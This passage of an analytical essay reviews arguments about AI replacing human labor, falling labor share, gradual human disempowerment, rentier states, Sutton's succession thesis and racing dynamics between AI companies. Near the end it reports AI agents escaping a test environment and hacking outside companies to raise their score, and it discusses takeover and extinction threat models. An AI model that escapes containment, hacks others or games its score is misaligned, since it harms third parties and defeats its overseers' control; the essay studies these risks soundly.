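leaving out the terms for technology. *K* is capital, including robots, and *L* is labor. With one unit of labor and 100 of capital, output is 121 and the wage is 11, or 9% of output. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 10,201 and the wage is 101, or 1%. People's share falls about as much as it did in the small economy, but this time their wages rise ninefold. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly finds that labor income can survive near full automation if capital grows fast enough or the remaining workers become productive enough.

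A falling share is therefore much easier to predict than falling wages. Benzell thinks there is a 70% chance that average wages will be higher a century after AGI than today, and a greater than 90% chance that workers' share will be much lower. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will be under 1% by then.

### Work that machines might never take over

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question the finite-cost premise in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper. They doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, because people watch sport to see human struggle and achievement. Benzell gives the example of a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin replies that he can easily imagine a virtual priest, but the family and their rabbi might not accept one.

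Restrepo's other conclusions may hold even if such work remains. Thompson and colleagues show that the economy can grow without limit even if AI never does every job, as long as it can do enough of them. Labor's share of income depends on how much people spend on human work as they get richer. If they always spent 10% of their income on services from people, labor's share could never fall below 10%. If they wanted only a fixed number of football matches and ceremonies, the share could still fall towards zero. Thompson and colleagues note that the model does not account for how spending shifts towards health care, education and entertainment as people grow richer.

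Physical work might also be hard to automate. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's observation that movement and perception are often harder for machines than logic. Restrepo lets the cost of automation vary from task to task and only requires it to be finite, so Bara is wrong to present his model as correcting an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate.

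Labor's share of income stays above zero if some essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of compute. If half of all spending always goes to physical work that only people can do, labor's share settles at 50%. The share can also stay positive if compute stops growing before AI can take over the physical work. Otherwise, high costs only delay the fall to zero. In Bara's numerical example, AI automates cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, at which point labor's share is zero.

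These dates are not forecasts. Bara treats an estimate of the world's compute per second as a yearly figure, which understates compute by a factor of about 30 million. He also compares it with only half a million full-time workers, which makes compute look more plentiful than it is. The example still shows that, as long as compute keeps growing, needing a lot of it to automate work delays Restrepo's result, and only the impossibility of automation would prevent it.

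Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply to Restrepo that "humans will indeed be missed", because somebody has to check what AI does and people have limited time for checking. Companies may profit from skipping the checks, and then produce a lot of output that scores well on the available measures but is not what people wanted.

Catalini and colleagues in effect reject the finite-cost premise for one kind of work, which is checking. Today's AI does check work unreliably, but they do not show that AI could never learn to do it well enough. Software called Lean already checks formal proofs reliably. Their case is stronger where customers want, or the law requires, a person to accept liability.

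### Will compute keep growing?

The growing-compute premise is also open to doubt. Thompson and colleagues point out that the yearly improvement in ordinary microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. The compute stock tripled in 2025, so growth can still be very fast. It cannot continue at that pace unless chips keep getting much cheaper, because spending on them would eventually exceed the size of the economy.

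Thompson and colleagues also expect some tasks to remain too expensive to automate for a long time. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than AI for some visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Another of their examples is now out of date. In 2025, the best AI score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 was 16% and the human average was 62%. They suggested that AI might need vastly more compute to catch up. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

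Much of the effect on incomes could come well before full automation. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labor's share of US income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Yet total labor income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because the economy is about a third larger. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes this as support for his view that a falling share need not mean falling income, though an unchanged total does little to help the people who have lost their jobs.

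Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that the US labor share had reached a record low by September 2026. She quotes an economist who says the country's recent productivity gains predate AI, so the low share is not good evidence that Restrepo's process has begun.

If it does begin, people's living standards will depend less on their wages and more on who owns the compute. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the income from it. Either could make people better off than they are now, as long as those who control the compute or the government keep paying.

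## Would people who are not needed lose control of their institutions?

According to the extension premise, people cannot count on a universal income to last, because they will lose control of civilization or their place in it once nobody needs their work.

Discussions of this premise often run three steps together:

1. Research and production no longer need people.
2. People lose influence over their institutions.
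3. People die out, or their civilization ends.

Each step needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent **disempowerment**, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it. Disempowered people could still live long and prosperous lives. Handing decisions to machines is not disempowerment as long as people can take those decisions back.

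### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for the second step. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions depend on people. An institution that needs people's work, taxes, attention or consent has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. As AI takes over what people do, the dependence weakens, and institutions can drift away from what people want even if no AI system ever seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues call this **gradual disempowerment**.

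Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone pays them to work. If AI does the work, spending power moves to whoever owns the AI, and production shifts toward what those owners buy. Employers also have reasons to switch to AI that are unrelated to quality, since employing people involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions. People who expect a skill to be automated soon have little reason to learn it, so human ability may decline before AI matches it.

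Culture depends on people too, because beliefs and customs need someone to hold them. A belief that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them, which limited the damage. AI systems that create, spread and respond to ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies would also adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people posted the conversations, so Sydney is weak evidence that a harmful idea could spread without people.

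Dependence also explains less than this argument suggests, because being needed gives people influence only if they can withhold what others need from them. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the labor of enslaved people but gave them no political rights.

### A state that lives on taxes from AI

The argument is easiest to follow in an imaginary country that produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. A 30% tax on both raises 30 units, and workers pay 18 of them, or 60%. AI then raises output to 1,000. Wages stay at 60 and profits rise to 940, so the same tax now raises 300. Workers still pay 18, but that is now 6% of tax revenue.

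The government's reasons for looking after its citizens change with these numbers. Suppose that a unit spent on schools used to raise later wages by 5 units, which brought in 1.5 units of tax. If AI makes skills less valuable, so that the same spending raises wages by only 2 units, the government gets back only 0.6 units in tax. It can afford schools more easily than ever, but the spending no longer pays for itself, so the government would need some other reason to fund them.

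The government can also afford to pay people. If it hands out 200 of its 300 units, workers have 242 units to spend after tax instead of 42. But more than four fifths of that comes from the government, so workers now depend on a government that used to get most of its money from them.

They would also find it harder to object. If human work adds to what machines produce, as in Restrepo's model, a month-long general strike would cut that month's output by only 6%. Protest has traditionally been the last resort, and it works partly because soldiers may refuse orders to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police and weapons would not face that risk, and it might use automated surveillance to find the organizers before the crowd gathered.

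Some historical evidence supports this. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European states became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

However, the imaginary country still has elections. Citizens who pay almost no tax can still dismiss the government if the courts, the tax office and the automated police obey the result. The example shows that the government has less reason to serve people, but not that it will stop. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to have less and less influence, as politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

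### Why obedient AI might not be enough

If one institution starts to fail people, another might correct it. Voters could make the state regulate companies, for example. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the failing institution can influence the others just as well. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and attitudes, and AI companies already have an incentive to oppose rules that would reduce their profits.

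Solving the problem in one area can also move it to another. The payments in the imaginary country solve the economic problem by making people rely on the state just as the state needs them less. If the government protects people from manipulative AI by regulating what AI may say, it gains power over what voters hear.

People could end up with less influence over their institutions than any of them wanted, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company's AI might lobby for lower taxes on data centers. A ministry's AI might save money by replacing the clerks who used to notice when a rule was cruel. Two rival states might both prefer to keep human officers in command, but because AI makes decisions faster, each might hand over command for fear that the other will do it first.

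This is a good argument that obedience to individual owners is not enough, but it doesn't show that AI could not help. An AI adviser might warn both states where they were heading and help them negotiate and verify a treaty. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. But they also say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

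### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them **rentier states**, and most depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a warning, because people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The statistical evidence is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons mix up the effect of oil with other differences between countries. Many of the Gulf monarchies, for example, were monarchies before anyone found oil there.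 Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, often from before those countries had oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that the effect of such wealth on a democracy depends on whether stable institutions are already in place, as they would be in most rich countries if AI profits began to fund their governments. But Norway also continued to tax its people heavily and to need their work, so its example doesn't show whether democracy can survive without that need.

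Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are further from the Norwegian case. Foreigners do most of the work there but have no vote. Citizens are much less needed, and they live well on generous benefits but have little say in how their rulers govern. If AI put everyone in the citizens' position, the second step of the argument would have come true but the third would not.

The comparison with oil states may also understate the risk, because even the richest oil state needs people as soldiers, officials and engineers, while a government with sufficiently capable AI might not.

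### Pensioners and children

Every society contains people who produce little, and many societies treat them well. Pensioners keep their votes, their property and their health care. Children cannot vote and own almost nothing, but the law protects them and the state pays for their schools. So people who are not needed do not always lose their rights.

Whether humanity as a whole would be protected in the same way depends on what protects these groups. Pensioners vote in large numbers and have usually paid for their pensions over a working life, and nearly every younger voter expects to become one. Children have parents who love them, and the state expects them to become workers and taxpayers. People with severe disabilities, who may never work, have relatives and lawyers to defend them and fellow citizens who feel a moral duty to them.

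Apart from their own votes, pensioners get nearly all of this protection from other people who have influence. If their pensions stopped, they could count on the anger of their working-age children, who pay taxes and serve in the army. If AI did all the work, everyone would be a dependant, including those children. The protection would then have to come from laws that the machines obeyed, from the owners of the machines, or from the machines themselves.

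Ownership may be less secure than it sounds. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the country's wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost their power to industrialists. The aristocrats lost influence because others grew richer much faster, but few starved and many kept their houses.

Dependants would also become cheaper to support. In the imaginary country, a tenth of the new output would be enough to give people everything the economy used to produce. Rulers might provide that much even if they cared about people only slightly. But the support would have to last through every change of ruler, and people would have little to bargain with if it ended.

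### Would people let it happen?

Most people would presumably notice that they were losing control, and many would object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios leave out this reaction. He points out that in the mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe, feedback always makes matters worse, and he thinks they say too little about social mechanisms that could counteract this, such as organized resistance, open conflict and differences between countries.

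The resistance Jedlička expects has many precedents. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects future resistance to be better organized, because AI threatens highly skilled professionals. He also expects countries to take different paths, with the European Union relying on workers' rights and social security and China on tight party control. These differences make him doubt that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

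Jedlička's most original point is that a forecast can change what it predicts. A rumor that a bank is about to fail can cause the run that ruins it. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over might instead provoke an upheaval that prevents the takeover. He calls such an upheaval a **social singularity**, and it could come before the feared technology exists.

The resistance might also be divided. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry, joined by people who have grown attached to AI companions. Someone who regards an AI as a friend may not vote to restrict it. Jedlička describes an experiment in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, even though the robots could not speak.

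The criticism is fair, but it does not refute the argument. Hollywood's writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts. The machine-breakers had much less, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. If influence comes from being needed, resistance is most likely to succeed early, while AI still depends on people, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička accepts that a society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

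### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people will keep control. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They also expect people and organizations to remain in charge, with more and more human work consisting of controlling AI.

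Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an invention does nothing until someone turns it into a product, others adopt the product, and organizations reorganize around it. When factories first got electricity, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. It took about 40 years to work out that they could put small motors anywhere and lay out the whole building in the order of the work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) concludes that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, so people have many opportunities to intervene.

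Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, describes two kinds of agent that succeed 70% of the time. One always manages the same 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those. The other fails unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Standard tests don't distinguish the two. When his team measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He thinks that, for now, people will work like crane operators, who decide where the load goes and leave the lifting to the machine.

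The most recent statement of the view, from November, is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, faster than the word "normal" may suggest, and take seriously the possibility of AI that automates AI research. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but think these need serious reform to go on serving their purpose.

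Some of the view's forecasts have done well. In May 2026, US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures come from the journalist Derek Thompson, and Kapoor and Narayanan discuss them in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* In his keynote, Narayanan also recalled Geoffrey Hinton's prediction a decade earlier that radiologists would be basically extinct within five years, but there are now more radiologists than when Hinton made it.

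But these figures would look much the same if Kulveit and colleagues were right. In the simple model they use to illustrate their argument, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones. A healthy labor market in 2026 is evidence against rapid replacement, but it does little to show what would happen at the end of a slow one.

The forecasts about what AI can do have fared worse. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which scientists find surprising connections between unrelated fields, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. Four months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. A defender could answer that Alpöge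 guided the work and that proofs are exactly the kind of checkable task at which Narayanan expects AI to excel. That is true, but it makes mathematics a very large exception. His claim about open-ended work has held up better, since the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment rejected both of the papers that AI agents wrote. (Kapoor helped to run that experiment.)

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticizes Narayanan's whole framework rather than particular forecasts. The project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to come out of it so capable that today's limits no longer matter. Narayanan accepts that his framework holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs. He doubts that self-improvement alone would cause one, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory, such as medical trials that can take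 10 to 15 years.

Slow adoption would not refute the extension premise. If organizations take thirty years to rebuild themselves around AI, people have that long to decide how much authority to give it, but they could still give it too much. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will eventually do any task that people can specify precisely. That leaves people the work that nobody has specified yet, such as figuring out what to do next. Narayanan thinks society would be very unlikely to leave that work to AI because of the unknown risks.

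His confidence therefore rests on what people will choose. He is closer to Kulveit and colleagues on this than the two camps' reputations suggest. He told the conference that a world in which AI owned and ran companies, and hired and fired people, would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI was well behaved. Unger and Narayanan (2026) add in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that the technology itself does not require total automation, since developers could put more effort into AI that makes people more capable. Kulveit and colleagues would agree that people could choose this, but they doubt that companies and states will when those that keep people in charge must compete with those that don't.

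Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that slow adoption offers no protection against deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital's computers does not have to wait for an organization to change its procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan propose making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to damage and quicker to recover.

### What would a world without people need?

Machines that outlived people would have to mine and refine metals, make chips, generate electricity and repair everything, including the repair robots. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith bets that today's AI could defeat humanity and take control of the Earth if it had three things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated AI production chain. He admits that he may be wrong about today's AI but doubts that he will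 be wrong about AI in three or four years.

Smith mentions this in passing and doesn't argue for it, but his conditions are useful because each describes something that AI currently gets from people. AI has made the most progress on autonomy. Agents can already work for days at a time, although their long-term memory still consists mostly of notes.

Robots are further behind. Smith mentions an automated laboratory where GPT-5 proposed experiments, ran them, learned from the results and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. But a laboratory is orderly and people deliver its supplies, and scientists who use such laboratories still have trouble fixing faults remotely. Repairing a power line after a storm or a pump at the bottom of a mine is much less predictable.

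The production chain is the hardest condition to meet. Software is only a small part of what AI needs. Modern chip factories move silicon wafers between machines automatically, but people install and repair the machines. The machines' parts come from thousands of suppliers around the world, which in turn depend on their own suppliers.

Machines that could make almost everything they needed would still eventually stop. If they could make everything except one kind of bearing, and had stored enough bearings for ten years, they would run for about ten years. The same applies to chips. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old when the year ended. If production had stopped then and every chip lasted exactly five years, two thirds of the stock would still have been working four years later and none a year after that, though in practice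 the electricity would have failed long before.

An AI system that got rid of people today would therefore soon destroy itself. One that planned ahead would have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace all of them, but this would not protect them from a war or an accident, which can happen without such planning. It also would not preserve everyone's influence in the meantime. The last few thousand technicians whom the machines needed could bargain hard for themselves, as oil engineers can, without winning anything for the rest of the population.

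People can lose their influence long before any of these conditions holds, because companies and governments can hand over decisions to AI while human workers still maintain the power stations. Self-sufficient machines matter mainly for the last step, from disempowerment to extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, thinks there is a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that kills them all, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He expects this process to begin with automated industries that can together sustain an economy without people. He puts most of that probability in the 2030s, with the last people dying by 2050. This is a personal estimate, and the dates are hard to believe because automating mines and chip factories would probably take longer.

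Kulveit and colleagues describe a quieter route, in which machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until food becomes too expensive. Eight billion people need about 100 watts of food energy each, or 0.8 trillion watts in total, only about 4% of the energy the world consumes today. But growing their food takes up nearly half of the planet's habitable land, and a machine economy might use that land for solar panels instead.

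High prices alone would not cause human extinction. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people live in many places and can adapt, so an argument for extinction has to explain why they would die out in every one. Governments would have to let their citizens starve or be unable to prevent it, and people who grew their own food would have to lose their land. If machines left even one habitable region alone, people could survive there, though they might have no say in what happened outside it.

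## Is the replacement of people inevitable?

People who expect to lose control of their institutions have an obvious reason to prevent it. The inevitability premise is that no person, company or government can or will prevent it. Vinge defended this premise by pointing to competition, as did El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, but Richard Sutton makes the fullest argument for it.

### Sutton's four steps

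In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", meaning that one or the other will take over humanity's leading role. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
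3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first step is true, but people can hold back a technology without agreeing about much else. In 1987, countries on both sides of the Cold War signed a treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Restraining AI might also require fewer parties to agree, since only a handful of companies can train the most capable models.

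The second step is hard to refute because it has no date. The argument may also work without it. Sutton regards large language models as a dead end because they don't learn from their own experience. But such models have since helped to settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics, though he had already set mathematics apart as more like computation than like learning about the world. Nobody fully understands how the models do this. Machines could therefore outdo people at most research before anyone works out what intelligence is, which would strengthen his conclusion.

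The third step is a prediction about a decision, and many people want a different one. A 2025 open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, over 50,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates.

The fourth step is the weakest. Intelligence explains much of humanity's power over other animals, but it is a poor predictor of which people have power. Presidents are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries, and many more intelligent people work for them. A superintelligence might likewise work for an owner, who would gain the resources and power. Sutton could fairly reply that no adviser has ever been so much more intelligent than a president. Even so, whether the AI would end up in charge depends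 on its goals and how well people can control it, as well as its intelligence.

"Inevitable" is also a strong word for a conclusion that requires four forecasts to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 66%.

Someone could accept every step of the argument without concluding that people will become redundant, because Sutton's conclusion allows for augmented humans. If people could greatly improve their own minds, they might keep doing the research and running the institutions. People who weren't augmented could still end up like the scientists in Chiang's story, with nothing original to publish.

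### Should people welcome it?

Sutton encourages people to feel good about succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he would count success as a triumph for science and the humanities. He also takes "the point of view of the universe", in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things replicate, so parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works. He sees designed minds as the next great stage because their makers would understand them and could change them on purpose.

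This last reason fits today's AI poorly. Developers design the training process but not what a model learns, and they often cannot explain what it has learned. In that respect, they are more like parents than Sutton suggests.

He also thinks the world is in a fairly bad state, which makes him open to change. He thinks most people have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons anyway. In his view, people can choose whether to celebrate AI systems as humanity's offspring or be horrified by them.

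Patel accepted all four steps but found little comfort in them. The Nazis were human too, he said, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Being open to change is not much of a guide either, because the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes. He suggested treating AI the way good parents treat children, giving them sound values without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values. Patel didn't think so, but pointed out that parents teach honesty without a complete theory of morality.

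Sutton then added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. It is hard to see how inevitable succession could meet this condition, since people can't volunteer for something they can't refuse.

### Do inventions arrive whatever people choose?

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, goes further than Sutton in its 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written". It claims that physical constraints and economic incentives will lead humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. This is a strong form of **technological determinism**. According to Mechanize, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

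The main evidence for inevitability is that different people keep inventing the same things. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. Kelly (2010) reports in *What Technology Wants* that at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railroad.

The electric train's six inventors are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary. If one of them had refused on principle, there would still have been electric trains. But they do not show that a society could not have refused, because none of the inventors' societies tried to. The examples are also a biased sample, because they leave out inventions that nobody pursued.

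In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to the essay point by point. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts or wagons, even though the Maya built long paved roads. The ancient Greeks made a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and nothing as complex appeared again until at least the 14th century. Many societies never developed a state. These cases refute the claim that every society invents the same things on the same schedule. They are weaker evidence against the claim that matters for AI, because the Aztecs got wheeled vehicles anyway when people who had them conquered the country.

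Drago also describes technologies that people deliberately brought forward. Governments subsidized renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, and the United States reached the moon long before it was profitable to go. He wants talented people to do the same for AI that assists workers, so that it can compete with AI that replaces them. He thinks this has to start soon, because once many people have lost their jobs, they won't have the money to buy such tools. This could plausibly change which technology comes first, but it doesn't show that anyone could keep AI that replaces workers from coming later.

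He is less fair when he argues that Mechanize wouldn't bother recruiting staff if it truly believed full automation was inevitable. A company can believe that full automation is coming regardless and still want to be the one that sells it.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast technology?

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's long-term future are mostly about how history works, not technical facts. It describes predictions that overestimated growth and others that underestimated it. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005, the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

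Modis had used an S-curve, which starts out like exponential growth and then flattens. The two are hard to tell apart in early data. Suppose 1% of people use a new technology and the share doubles every year. After three years, 8% use it. On an S-curve that starts at the same point and levels off at 100%, 7.5% would use it by then, a difference that survey error could hide. After six years, the exponential forecast is 64% and the S-curve forecast is 39%.

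Fisher and Severini argue that to be certain AI will transform society, someone has to be certain of three things: that a non-biological intelligence is possible and that people could recognize one, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. The first has become much easier to accept since they wrote in January 2025. Some of the skepticism they report is also less convincing now, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that a model trained on human behavior could do better than people. The other two requirements are as uncertain as before. Recent progress makes very capable AI likely, but a war, a shortage or a decision could still prevent it.

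### When have people held a technology back?

Mechanize argues that countries could restrict nuclear power, the best-known example of restraint, because they had coal, gas and dams instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. The essay concludes that people can delay or regulate a technology that gives a quick, overwhelming advantage, but can't give it up.

Nuclear weapons are a better example of restraint than this suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Dozens of other countries could probably build one but haven't, partly because allies protect them, inspectors visit their reactors, and an attempt would bring sanctions. So people have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, although no great power has given them up.

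Three other cases help show what makes restraint work. The ozone treaty succeeded largely because industry found substitutes. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again. Scientists have been able to clone mammals since 1996, but there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned human. Many countries ban human cloning, and few people would gain much from it. The treaty against biological weapons took effect in 1975 without a system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program for years afterward.

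| Technology | What happened | Gain from going ahead alone | Chance that others notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Nearly eliminated | Small, once there were substitutes | High |
| Human cloning | No confirmed births | Small | Moderate |
| Biological weapons | Banned, with major cheating | Doubtful | Low |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | Large | Fairly high |

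AI is most like nuclear weapons, because the gain from developing it while others hold back could be very large. It may be harder to restrain because AI models, unlike warheads, make money as soon as they go on sale. The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need data centers that use as much electricity as a city, but an improved algorithm is easier to hide because it fits on a memory stick.

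### Why rivals might race

Competition is the strongest reason to expect people to fail. Suppose companies A and B each choose between caution and racing. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. So A should race whatever B does, and so should B. They both end up with 1, although they could both have had 3 by being cautious. Game theorists call this a **prisoner's dilemma**.

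Now suppose that racing against a cautious rival pays 2 instead of 4.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both companies are cautious, neither gains by switching to racing, because it would get 2 instead of 3. Joint caution is therefore stable. Joint racing is also stable, because a company that slows down alone drops from 1 to 0. Which one happens depends on what each company expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability *p*, A gets 3*p* on average from caution and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so caution is better for A when *p* is above one half.

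Caution is harder to justify when there are more companies. If a single racer is enough to remove the benefit of caution for everyone else, a company with five rivals has to expect all five to be cautious. If it is 90% sure of each, independently, the chance that all five will be cautious is 59%, and caution is still worthwhile. At 85%, the chance falls to 44%, and the company should race.

### Which table fits AI?

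The first table is the popular choice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out that a company or country that slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. About 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and American companies also fear losing their lead to China.

However, racing may be dangerous for the winner too. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the incident forced the company to pause its own training. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, fears in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

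A fairly small risk can be enough to change the table. Suppose that racing alone pays 4 if all goes well, but has a probability *q* of causing a disaster that costs the winner 20. The average payoff is

4(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 4 − 24*q*,

which is less than the 3 from joint caution once *q* is above 1/24, or about 4%. The dispute over which table is right is therefore partly a dispute over how likely people are to lose control of AI, and how bad that would be.

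Unfortunately, everyone has to see the danger. If A believes in the second table but B believes in the first, B will race. A can work this out, so A will race as well.

The tables also apply only if the companies choose once. If they choose every few months and can see what the other did, both may stay cautious even with the payoffs in the first table. A company that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and then 1 each time after its rival starts racing, whereas a company that keeps it gets 3 every time. Keeping it is better as long as each round has more than a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. But if one company could gain an unbeatable lead in a single round, most clearly through an intelligence explosion, there might be no later round in which to punish it.

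A government could make trust unnecessary by punishing any company that races. A penalty of 2 would lower the payoffs for racing in the first table from 4 to 2 and from 1 to −1, making caution the better choice whatever the other company does. No government can impose such penalties on both the United States and China, so an agreement between them would have to rely on inspection and on each side's ability to respond to violations.

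### Proposals to slow down

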